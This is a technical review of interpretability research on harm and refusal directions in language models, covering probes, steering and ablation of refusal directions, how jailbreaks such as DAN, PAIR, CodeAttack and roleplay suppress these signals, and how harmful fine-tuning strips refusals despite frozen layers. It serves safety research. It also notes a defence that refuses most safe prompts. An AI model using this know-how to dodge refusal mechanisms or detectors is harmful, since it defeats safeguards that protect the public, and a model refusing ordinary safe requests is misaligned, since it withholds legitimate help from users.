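Reblitz-Richardson measured a d′ of 5.01 between harmful and harmless requests along one direction in GPT-OSS-20B, at the end of the request. If the scores are normal with equal variance, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would catch 99.6% of the harmful requests. He has not run the patching test that would show whether GPT-OSS uses this direction to refuse, so the evidence linking the separation to refusal is only correlational.

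Reblitz-Richardson did test harm directions by steering two other models and, as in the reply-inversion test, counting the replies that flipped to the opposite judgement of harm. Steering flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. He repeated the Llama test with a better control, using pushes of equal size along the harm direction and random directions. This time the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed the model towards judging requests safe. His steering evidence therefore rests on Qwen, for which the paper gives no comparable random-direction figure.

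His patching experiment on matched requests in OLMo-3 included a random control. In the first 23 pairs, copying everything shifted the activations by 0.083 along the refusal direction, copying only the harm direction shifted them by 0.026, and copying three random directions shifted them by 0.0005. The harm direction therefore had a real effect, though it was close to the smallest the experiment could detect (0.024). It accounted for about a third of the full shift, so most of the shift came from outside the direction a harm probe would use. The experiment also measured an internal score rather than how often the model refused.

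Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, make the much stronger claim that the probe's direction also causes the model's behaviour. They fitted probes for unsafe text in eight small models, four of which generate text. The probes worked very well on some subjects, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.99 for finance in Llama-3.2-3B, but only about 0.75 for toxicity. To show that the direction is causal, they subtracted a multiple of it from the activations of unsafe texts that the probe had flagged. Nearly all the texts then counted as safe, while random directions had a negligible effect. They describe this as a "near-total reversal of the model's behavior".

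The test did not measure the model's behaviour, because Ermellino and colleagues fed the edited activations back into the same probe. With w as the probe's weights, ŵ as the same vector scaled to length one, and s(h) as its score, the edit gives

s(h − αŵ) = s(h) − α‖w‖

The score falls by α‖w‖ for any activation, so a large enough α always produces the label "safe". A probe trained on random labels would pass the same test. The random control fails to produce that label because a random direction in n dimensions changes the score by only about α‖w‖/√n, which is about 45 times less for the 2,048 dimensions of Llama-3.2-1B. The other four models are text encoders such as BERT, which don't answer requests and so have no refusals to reverse.

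Ermellino and colleagues provide good evidence of separability, but no evidence that the models use it. Tiwari and colleagues recorded both the probe's score and the model's answers in Gemma, and the two often changed by very different amounts. Ermellino and colleagues could have run a similar test on their four generative models by putting the edited activations back into each model and having it generate an answer.

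### When an edit creates its own effect

Even when an edit changes behaviour, it may have put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. With a d′ of 5, steering a typical harmless request by the full distance between the classes gives it the score of a typical harmful one. Steering it three times as far gives a score ten standard deviations above the harmful average. The later layers were not trained on such activations, so their output is weak evidence of how the model handles real requests. Ablation can cause the same problem, because it sets the component along a direction to zero. If harmless requests normally score 6 and harmful ones 14, zero is below the normal score for either class.

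Checking that the output is still coherent catches the worst cases. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated a direction averaged over GPT-OSS's chain of thought, 88% of refusals disappeared, but only because the model had stopped writing coherently. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt left the text coherent and removed 4% of refusals.

Coherent output doesn't rule out a subtler problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change behaviour through a pathway that the model normally leaves dormant. Suppose that one component of an activation is 4 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, but no later layer reads it. A second component could trigger a refusal, but it is 0 for both requests. Now patch from the harmful request into the harmless one along the diagonal between the two components:

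v = (v_unread + v_dormant) / √2

The two requests differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds 2 to each component. The dormant component rises from 0 to 2, a value it has in neither run, and the model refuses. Copying the whole activation would have left the dormant component at 0 and caused no refusal, so the refusal under the patch does not show that v carries the model's representation of harm.

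Makelov and colleagues found such directions inside MLPs in two tasks, one about names and one about recalling facts. They think the problem is less likely when patching the running total between layers, where most harm probes read. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute that these pathways are dormant.

Tanyel and Ayvaz proposed comparing the result of any such test with the effect of copying the whole activation. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an effect in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a direction to change the model's verdict on a film review. Copying along it moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire review, so the rest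 of the activation must have had about twice the effect of the swap, in the opposite direction. When they changed only the training objective, from rewarding a larger effect to matching the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses that direction.

Difference-of-means directions are less prone to this bias because they aren't trained to produce an effect. They aren't entirely free of it, though, since Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction by its effect on refusals.

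### When a real effect stays hidden

Redundancy is the most common reason for a false null result. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the attention head contributing most to the refusal direction supplied under 12% of the heads' total contribution, and reaching 80% took 67 heads. Disabling any one of them might change little, even though refusal depends on them together. Makelov and colleagues also cite work by McGrath and others, who found backup components that become active only after other components are ablated.

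An edit can also miss an effect if it is made at too late a layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson removed harmful content from a request's activations. Patching at layers 8, 12 and 14 reduced refusal, but patching at layer 16 had almost no effect, apparently because earlier layers had already determined the refusal. Someone who tested only layer 16 could have concluded that the content made no difference. An edit also can't increase refusals in a model that already refuses everything. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) lists this problem among the ways such measurements go wrong.

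Removing the refusal direction clearly affects which harmful requests OLMo-3 refuses, but the size and even the sign of the effect depend on how and where the direction is removed. Editing the weights to remove it reduced refusals from 57.5% to zero, while removing it from the output of layer 16 raised them from 62% to 78%. That net rise understates the effect of the layer 16 edit, which changed 50 of 100 decisions, with 33 requests newly refused and 17 newly answered. Removing any of five random directions instead changed no decisions.

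A null result is therefore informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. A positive control can check this by applying the same measurement to something that should give a clear result. Reblitz-Richardson used one when measuring how far the refusal direction overlaps with a set of moral directions at the last token of OLMo-3's template. Held-out moral directions should have overlapped strongly with the rest of the set, but their overlap was only 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions with the same statistics as the activations reached 0.56. Since the measurement could not pick out even moral directions at that token, a low overlap for refusal would not have shown that refusal does not depend on moral content.

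## Whether separability predicts resistance to jailbreaks

A model can use its harmfulness direction to decide when to refuse and still be easy to jailbreak, because a clean separation between ordinary harmful and harmless prompts does not limit how far a jailbreak can move a request along that direction.

### Margin and shift

Suppose two models refuse any request that scores above 0.5 on a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 1. Scores in each group are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in model A and 0.25 in model B. A jailbreak lowers the score of every harmful request by 0.6 in model A and by 0.3 in model B.

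| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| d′ on ordinary requests | 10 | 4 |
| Ordinary harmful requests refused | almost 100% | 98% |
| Fall in score under attack | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Attacked requests refused | 16% | 79% |

With σ for the standard deviation and δ for the fall in score, the share of attacked requests that a model refuses is

Φ(d′/2 − δ/σ)

In both models, the average harmful request scores 0.5 above the threshold, and model A's larger d′ comes entirely from a smaller spread among ordinary requests. The attack pushes the average harmful request below the threshold in model A, where it moves scores by six standard deviations against a margin of five, but not in model B, where it moves them by 1.2 against a margin of two. A larger d′ therefore helps only if the attack's effect, in standard deviations, doesn't grow along with it.

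AUROC would not reveal the problem even if it were measured on attacked requests. Model A's scores for these requests average 0.4, which is still four standard deviations above the average for harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.998, compared with 0.976 for model B. A separate filter using model A's scores could lower its threshold to 0.2 and catch 98% of the attacked requests, with false alarms on about 2% of harmless ones. The model's own threshold is set by training and is harder to change.

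Researchers met the same problem in image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, showed that in real image datasets, pictures of different classes lie well apart. They proved that a classifier could then be both accurate and robust, as long as its output f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near the data it changes no faster than some rate L:

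|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

If a picture scores m above the threshold, no change smaller than m/L can push it below. Well-separated data make a small L possible, but training may not produce one. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall in practice to training methods that either fail to impose local Lipschitzness or generalise poorly. Similarly, models A and B have the same margin but differ in how strongly their scores react to the attack.

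The comparison is limited because Yang and colleagues measured separation between the pictures themselves, not between activations inside a network. Attacks on images also usually have to be small, while a jailbreak can surround a request with pages of other text, so there may be no useful bound on ‖x − x′‖ for jailbreaks.

### Harm scores of successful attacks

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), Luo, Deng and colleagues tested whether a harm score predicts which jailbreaks succeed. They trained a classifier to tell harmful prompts from safe ones using attention patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it reached an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out prompts. They then gave the model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each once in plain form and once wrapped in a jailbreak. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

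| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that drew a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC: harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC: successful against failed attempts | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The jailbreaks made the model more dangerous and the requests harder to recognise as harmful. Among the wrapped requests, a successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time. A filter built on the score therefore mostly stops attacks that would have failed anyway. With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, it blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (15%).

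Luo and colleagues present this as a warning about how developers validate filters, but the reversed ranking also supports the optimistic view of separability. The attacks that failed were mostly those in which the request still registered as harmful inside the model, as one would expect if recognising harm protects the model.

Mildly harmful requests could explain part of the pattern, since they would score low and also be easier to get answered. The ranking was reversed for plain requests too, although only five of those succeeded. But the association persisted when Luo and colleagues controlled for each request's plain score, its plain outcome and the type of wrapper. How far a wrapper lowered the score was much less informative than the final score. Among requests that the model had refused in plain form, the final score ranked the new successes with an AUROC of 0.254, while the change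 in score gave 0.421, close to chance. In the two-model example, too, the outcome depends on where the score ends up, not only on how far it falls.

The sample is small, and a second judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, though the AUROC stayed at 0.220. Across seven stronger attacks, the pooled AUROC was 0.313, with a 95% interval of 0.212 to 0.422. None of these attacks targeted the harm score. Derya and Sunar conclude in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) that strong detection of known attacks does not imply robustness against someone who designs an attack around the detector.

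Comparisons between models seem to give less support to the view that separability predicts resistance. Luo and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.982 for harm classifiers on five models. Three of these models received the same 100 wrapped requests and gave harmful answers to 10% (Qwen), 27% (Llama) and 70% (Mistral). Mistral answered 68% of the harmful requests even without a wrapper, so disguise can't be the main cause of its failures. Even with AUROCs this high, the models could still have real differences in d′, which the paper does not report.

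The main classifier also used a nonlinear method, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Logistic regression was about as good on familiar prompts, with an AUROC near 0.98, but its average fell to 0.55 on paraphrased prompts, translated prompts and a separate collection of jailbreaks, compared with 0.75 for XGBoost. Two classifiers that separate familiar prompts about equally well can therefore perform very differently on altered prompts.

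### Do jailbreaks hide the harm?

If successful jailbreaks work by disguising requests, they should reduce the model's harmfulness signal, and restoring that signal should stop them. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery examined this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), using 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. They computed each harmfulness direction from harmful requests and similarly worded harmless rewrites, which removes much of the difference in form that many probes respond to instead of harmfulness.

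Successful jailbreaks lowered the signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models, but the size of the reduction did not track how often a jailbreak worked. A jailbreak involving poems caused one of the largest reductions but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna-13B, while another caused a smaller reduction and succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen1.5-14B.

Ball and colleagues then averaged the shift in activations that each type of jailbreak causes and subtracted it while the model processed attacks that had previously succeeded. They repeated this after removing the harmfulness component from the shift. The table shows how many attacks still succeeded.

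| Model | Random direction subtracted | Jailbreak shift subtracted | Jailbreak shift without harmfulness subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 61% | 0% | 30% |
| MPT-7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |

In Vicuna-13B, subtracting the full shift stopped 64 percentage points more attacks than subtracting a random direction. When the shift excluded its harmfulness component, the advantage fell to 18 points. Most of the effect in Vicuna therefore depended on harmfulness, compared with roughly half in Qwen and almost none in MPT-7B. The table omits two Llama 3 models because their published figures and standard deviations in the last column are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

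The direction may represent refusal as well as harmfulness, so some of what looks like a failure to recognise harm may be a failure to refuse. Adding the direction to harmless questions made the models refuse, and activations near the end of the instruction can also carry information about the coming refusal. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the request instead, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT-7B.

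Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, separated these possibilities by measuring at both the tokens of the request and the template tokens that open the model's answer. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and placed both in four roleplay settings. In these settings, average refusal of harmful requests fell from 41–99% to 0–10% across four models.

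At each place, let r be the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations without roleplay, and let δ be the same difference with it. The share of the original contrast that survives is

ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

In the later layers of three models, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request's tokens, even when roleplay had overcome the refusal. At the start of the answer, ρ was only 0.09 to 0.14 for these requests, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 for requests that the models still refused. This is strong evidence for the third view, because in attacks that worked, a probe on the request's tokens could still find most of the usual difference.

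The contrast at the start of the answer needs cautious interpretation. The model is about to choose its first word there, so if it is going to answer both requests, their activations should be similar regardless of why it answers. More than two-thirds of the contrast disappeared even when the model still refused. ρ compares averages without accounting for spread, so it can't be converted into d′. In the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts had a system message and the roleplay prompts didn't, which might itself have affected refusal. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its results were similar (0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer).

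Interventions give better evidence about causes. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing contrast back at the start of the answer, refusal reached 100% in the best settings, but they tested this on the same requests they had used to compute the contrast. In later tests on held-out requests, related edits also made the models refuse harmless requests. One edit raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. These edits made the models more likely to refuse in general and did not restore their ability to refuse harmful requests selectively.

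Jailbreaks differ in which signal they suppress. *HARC* measured the activations of Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of attack that had succeeded:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which uses a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, which presents the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The third view explains DAN well, and the optimistic view explains CodeAttack. PAIR is hard to explain if the refusal direction alone determines the outcome, because the attacks succeeded while that direction was active. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals were also strong once the model had begun writing a harmful answer. A probe on the answer could therefore detect attacks that a probe on the request misses.

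### Probes that predict success

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes directly on whether jailbreaks succeed, using 10,800 attempts that covered 35 attack types and 300 harmful requests. Since every request was harmful, the probes couldn't predict the outcome merely by recognising harm. They used the prompt's final token and were more than 80% accurate in three of five models and at least 70% accurate in the other two.

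Much of that accuracy may come from recognising the type of attack. Success rates differed greatly between types (in the Mistral model, for instance, the median was 26% and the highest was above 90%), so a probe that identified the attack could often predict the result. Kirch and colleagues tested this by training on nine of the ten most successful attack types and testing on the tenth. Accuracy was often worse than random guessing, and the average was typically under 70%. The probes transferred consistently well only in the Mistral model.

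Luo and colleagues' outcome probes transferred better, but across a narrower range of attacks. On wrapped requests to Llama, their probe had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with about 0.77 for a baseline that used only each wrapper type's success rate. The probe's AUROC was 0.875 on a wrapper type left out of training and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks. Llama's internal state thus contains information that a harm score does not capture about whether an attack will work, although some of that information is specific to the kind of attack.

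These results seem to conflict with Ball and colleagues' finding that the shift caused by one type of jailbreak could be used to stop other types, possibly because the two studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken requests with plain ones, which captures anything that jailbreaks have in common. Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, so properties common to all jailbreaks cancelled out. Jailbreaks could share a general effect and still differ in what makes each succeed.

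Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models. The nonlinear probes changed compliance rates more strongly and reliably than the linear ones. A linear probe may therefore miss some of the structure that determines whether an attack works, even when it predicts outcomes fairly well.

The closest apparent match between an internal measurement and robustness comes from Park, Kim and colleagues' *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). They kept the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, for example by giving the model an agreeable or conscientious personality. In Llama-2-13B, the average position of the activations along a probe's direction correlated with the attack success rate (r = 0.94).

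This correlation rests on six system prompts, one model and one attack. Park and colleagues had also trained the probe to separate successful attacks from failed ones, using 300 examples from those same six conditions. With an attack success rate of p, the average position in any condition is

average = p × (average for successes) + (1 − p) × (average for failures)

If successes score about the same in every condition, and so do failures, the average score is a linear function of p. Any probe that predicts the outcomes accurately will then show a correlation close to 1, whatever property it has learned. On 15 system prompts the probe had not seen, the correlation fell to 0.61 (37% of the variance). Park and colleagues do not claim that the direction has a causal role.

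Park and colleagues' behavioural results are more useful here. None of the seven models they tested answered a harmful request without a jailbreak, whichever personality it had. But a conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%, a weakness that testing with plain requests did not reveal. The researchers did not measure how separable harmful and harmless requests were under each system prompt, so it is unknown whether a measure such as d′ would have revealed it.

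### Training the classes apart

Training experiments come closer to testing the advice in *DeepSight* that developers should retrain poorly separated models to push the classes apart. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a triplet loss. This loss compares an activation a with a positive example p, which it should resemble, and a negative example n, which it should not:

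max(0, distance(a, p) − distance(a, n) + m)

The loss is zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin m. For a harmful prompt and answer, the positive example p was the average harmful activation in the new model, and the negative example n was the original model's activation. For a harmless pair, p was the original model's activation and n was the new harmful average. Training therefore moved harmful activations away from their old positions and gathered them together, while keeping harmless activations in place and far from the harmful group.

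Simko and colleagues attacked the resulting models in two ways, by searching for text and by altering the embeddings, the numbers a model receives in place of words. Two automated judges, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, scored the answers. Circuit breakers, an earlier defence, also move harmful activations away from their original positions, but don't explicitly separate them from harmless ones. In the adversarial version of triplet training, a small network distorted the activations to produce harder harmful examples.

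| Defence | Text attack: HarmBench | Text attack: StrongREJECT | Embedding attack: HarmBench | Embedding attack: StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| Triplet training | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Adversarial triplet training | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

These are large improvements over the original model. The text attack covered 80 harmful behaviours, so even a 0% result is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The embedding attack covered 41 behaviours, with the worst of six attempts counted for each.

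Simko and colleagues retrained the model without the loss term that pushes harmless activations away from harmful ones, and the defence performed about as well overall. The full version did better against text attacks, and the reduced version did better against embedding attacks. The term therefore added little overall, which suggests that separating the classes was not the main cause of the defence's robustness. However, the classes may still have moved apart in the reduced version, because training displaced the harmful activations anyway.

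The disagreement between the judges also suggests that the model's responses changed. For the triplet-trained model under the embedding attack, HarmBench counted 27 of the 41 behaviours as successes and StrongREJECT counted 5. Simko and colleagues explain that HarmBench tends to judge an answer by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. They designed the model to break down on harmful prompts, so in some of these cases it probably began to comply and then became incoherent, which may protect the public but isn't a refusal.

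### Training harm and refusal together

*HARC* set out to strengthen the link from recognising harm to refusing. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the template's last token and the refusal direction. The losses on a request are

harmful: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

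harmless: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

A similar pair of losses applied to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Training also included refusal examples and a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts.

These losses push each cosine to be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, but no term makes refusal depend on harmfulness. The first half of each loss therefore widens the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, much as contrastive training would. *HARC* thus tests stronger recognition and stronger refusal together, and a success can't show which of them mattered.

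An ablation does show how much came from teaching the model to write refusals. In the table, harm is averaged over three kinds of attack, and over-refusal is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harm | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: harm | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
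| Refusal examples and penalty | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, plus losses on the request | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus losses on request and answer | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Refusal examples and the penalty accounted for about 70% of the full method's reduction in harm in Llama and 50% in Qwen. The losses on activations provided the rest and also reduced over-refusal, so they seem to have made refusals more selective rather than just more frequent. But every version with these losses also used refusal examples, so the ablation doesn't measure the effect of changing the activations alone.

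Strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing can't help much when a model does not recognise a request as harmful, as with CodeAttack. After the full training, CodeAttack's harm score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen, and both models still represented its requests among harmless ones. *HARC* attributes this to the lack of a harm signal for the training to strengthen. Adding preference training (DPO) reduced the score in Llama to 0.060, but *HARC* does not report whether the model had also become better at recognising these requests.

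The two training methods are difficult to compare because their evaluations have different strengths.

| | Triplet training | *HARC* |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Text attack success: 40% to 0% (StrongREJECT) | Average harm over four attacks: 0.430 to 0.092 |
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Over-refusal | No dedicated test | XSTest: 10.9% to 3.5%; CoCoNot: 7.4% to 8.1% |
| Attacks | Optimised against each model | Prompts from existing collections |

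*HARC* reports average harm ratings as attack success rates. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5, converted to run from 0 to 1, so the 0.092 does not mean that 9% of attacks worked. An average of 0.25, for example, could mean that a quarter of the answers complied fully and the rest were refusals, or that every answer gave only general information with a warning.

Over-refusal matters because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. In *HARC*'s comparison, the RepBend method had a lower average harm score on Llama (0.078), but it refused 88% of XSTest's safe prompts. Simko and colleagues checked that triplet training preserved general abilities. Accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 75.4% to 74.3%, so the model didn't refuse everything, but such a test would not show whether it refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

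Triplet training was tested against harder attacks, because the attacker could search for weaknesses in the defended model itself. *HARC* used fixed prompts and did not test an attacker who knew about the training. Its results were stable over three training runs, but it ran each rival method only once, and even identically trained models can differ in which jailbreaks work on them. Neither study reports d′ or the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate before and after training, so their results don't show how the size of the gain in robustness relates to any change in how cleanly the model separates harmful from harmless requests.

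## Whether separability predicts resistance to fine-tuning

When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the model may have stopped telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart but refuse less often. In the first case, clearer separation should make the model more resistant, because a wider gap between harmful and harmless requests should take longer to close. A wider gap offers no such protection if it survives while the refusals disappear.

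A frozen probe tells these cases apart better than a refitted one, which may pick up a direction that had nothing to do with refusal before. Suppose fine-tuning turns the difference between harmful and harmless activations through an angle θ, and the activations scatter equally in every direction. The frozen probe's separation then falls to

d′(frozen) = d′ cos θ

If fine-tuning rotates the direction that separates harmful from harmless content by 60°, the separation measured along a frozen probe's direction halves, while the separation measured with a refitted probe does not change. When a frozen probe fails, the information may therefore only have changed direction, and refitting the probe can show how much of it remains.

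### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Cao and colleagues applied frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on three instruction datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA), using three random seeds per dataset. These 120 runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The other 18 runs updated all the weights of two of the models, using only the instruction datasets.

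Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 versions, meaning the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the instruction data caused nearly all of the weakening. Only OLMo-2-13B also refused less after fine-tuning on the mathematics problems.

The separation hardly changed at the request's last token. AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 versions, and d′ stayed between 97% and 113% of its original value. One version of Ministral-8B answered 91.7% of the harmful requests, yet its frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.9992. The separation remaining at this token was almost unrelated to the rise in compliance (rank correlation of 0.16).

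The probes lost much more of their d′ at the template's last token. The table gives the median share of the original d′ that remained, for versions whose refusal weakened and for versions that kept it.

| Probe and test requests | Request's last token: weakened | Request's last token: kept | Template's last token: weakened | Template's last token: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 103% | 101% | 38% | 87% |
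| Refitted probe | 103% | 102% | 67% | 95% |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 102% | 101% | 51% | 90% |
| Frozen probe, pairs of equal length | 102% | 101% | 41% | 87% |
| Frozen probe, XSTest | 96% | 99% | 80% | 96% |
| Frozen probe, unseen sources | 84% | 94% | 46% | 89% |
| Frozen probe for request length | 99% | 99% | 58% | 72% |

Only the harmful requests' scores moved at the template's last token. Where refusal weakened, the distance between the class averages fell to 53% of its original value. The spread of the scores also grew by 30%, because some harmful requests moved much further than others. A general drop in the tendency to refuse would have moved both classes together, so the pattern looks more like a weaker link between recognising harm and refusing.

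One of the harmful requests asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for tools to scrape email addresses. Requests are scored on a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1. Training on Alpaca lowered this request's score from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template's last token, and the model complied. At the request's last token, the score rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90.

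The more compliance rose, the less separation remained at the template's last token. The rank correlation was −0.87 across all 138 versions and between −0.93 and −0.69 within individual models.

Some of the loss at this token is unrelated to harm. Answers begin there, so fine-tuning a model to write them may also degrade other information at that token. The last row of the table shows results for a probe of whether a request is longer than the median for its class. This length probe lost separation in every version, but the harm probe lost more where refusal weakened and less where it held. In all eight models, the harm probe's separation was also lower in every version with weakened refusal than in any version that kept refusing, while the length probe showed this pattern in only two models.

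Refitting the harm probe recovered a little under half of the loss, so this part of the information had moved to other directions. A linear probe could not recover the rest.

The choice of test requests matters more than the choice of probe. On XSTest's pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, the versions with weakened refusal differed much less from the others. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, they even kept slightly more separation (94% against 91%, and 101% against 96%). Chat models also tend to refuse some of the safe XSTest prompts. If fine-tuning lowers the scores of safe and unsafe prompts alike, the distance between them can stay the same while the model refuses both less often.

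On requests from sources the probes had never seen, the original models' AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary harmless requests, and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless requests written to look harmful. For these requests, fine-tuning also reduced the separation at the last token of the request, leaving 84% of it where refusal weakened and 94% where refusal held. Recognition therefore stayed fully intact only on the standard datasets. A modest loss of recognition could contribute to weaker refusals, though the loss of separation at the template's last token was far larger.

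*Q-realign* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning makes harmless and malicious inputs markedly less separable across layers as models become more harmful. Part of its evidence comes from decoding answers from intermediate layers, which measures what the model is about to write. This evidence may therefore be more similar to a reading at the last token of the template than to one at the last token of the request.

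*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning affected class separation differently in two guard models, which screen content for other systems. In LlamaGuard-3, a measure of separation fell from 0.62 to 0.47. In WildGuard, the same measure rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, while the refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so refusals fell from seven to one.

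### Fine-tuning on harmful data

An attacker would train on harmful examples instead. Lee and colleagues trained six chat models on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and applied frozen probes at the template's last token. They drew both the harmful and harmless test prompts from one collection, because a classifier that only counts words can separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. On their harder set, such a classifier reached only 0.834 to 0.846.

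After the models were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the frozen probes had AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, and they beat word counting in 67 of these. The probes therefore still largely ranked harmful content above harmless content, but the original threshold was at most 60% accurate in 49 combinations, where guessing gives 50%. Lee and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a shift of the whole score distribution, and accuracy was lower where the scores had moved further.

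These probes were fitted on the same prompts they were tested on, using the original models' activations, which somewhat inflates the AUROCs. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B with new prompts, AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, compared with 0.813 for word counting. Choosing a new threshold from harmless prompts alone raised the average accuracy over the two classes from 60% to 71%. A developer could therefore recover some of a detector's accuracy without any harmful examples, though this would not restore the model's refusals.

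Much of the separability did not depend on safety training, as in the earlier comparisons of base, chat and abliterated models. Lee and colleagues fitted new probes to three base models and got AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the corresponding chat models.

However, the chat models had higher AUROCs than the base models at every layer tested, which gives the optimistic view some support. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.944 in the base model and 0.972 in the chat model. If the scores are normal with equal variance, these correspond to d′ values of about 2.2 and 2.7. The researchers used the chat template for both, and its tokens, which are unfamiliar to base models, may have lowered the base models' results.

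### Restoring refusal and protecting it

Lee and colleagues tested whether the attacked models could still turn this information into refusals. They ran the original and attacked models side by side on the same text and, at one layer, copied the original model's whole activation into the attacked model for the prompt and each new token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying at layer 12 produced at most 5% refusals, while copying at layer 15 produced 77% to 91%, compared with 92% to 96% for the original model. Although the attack had also changed the later layers, they could still turn an intact activation into a refusal.

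Freezing the layers up to that depth, so that fine-tuning cannot change them, did not stop the attack. When Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers and repeated the attack, refusal fell to 1% or less. The other five models had refusal rates of at most 3% with the same defence. In Llama, copying now restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28 onwards, so the damage had moved into the layers that the attacker could still train.

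The frozen version of Llama is a counterexample to the idea that separation protects refusal. Every prompt produces exactly the same activations in its first 18 layers as in the original model, so d′ at those layers is unchanged at the last token of both the request and the template. Separation may have fallen in later layers, but clean separation in more than half of the layers did not stop the attack from removing the refusals.

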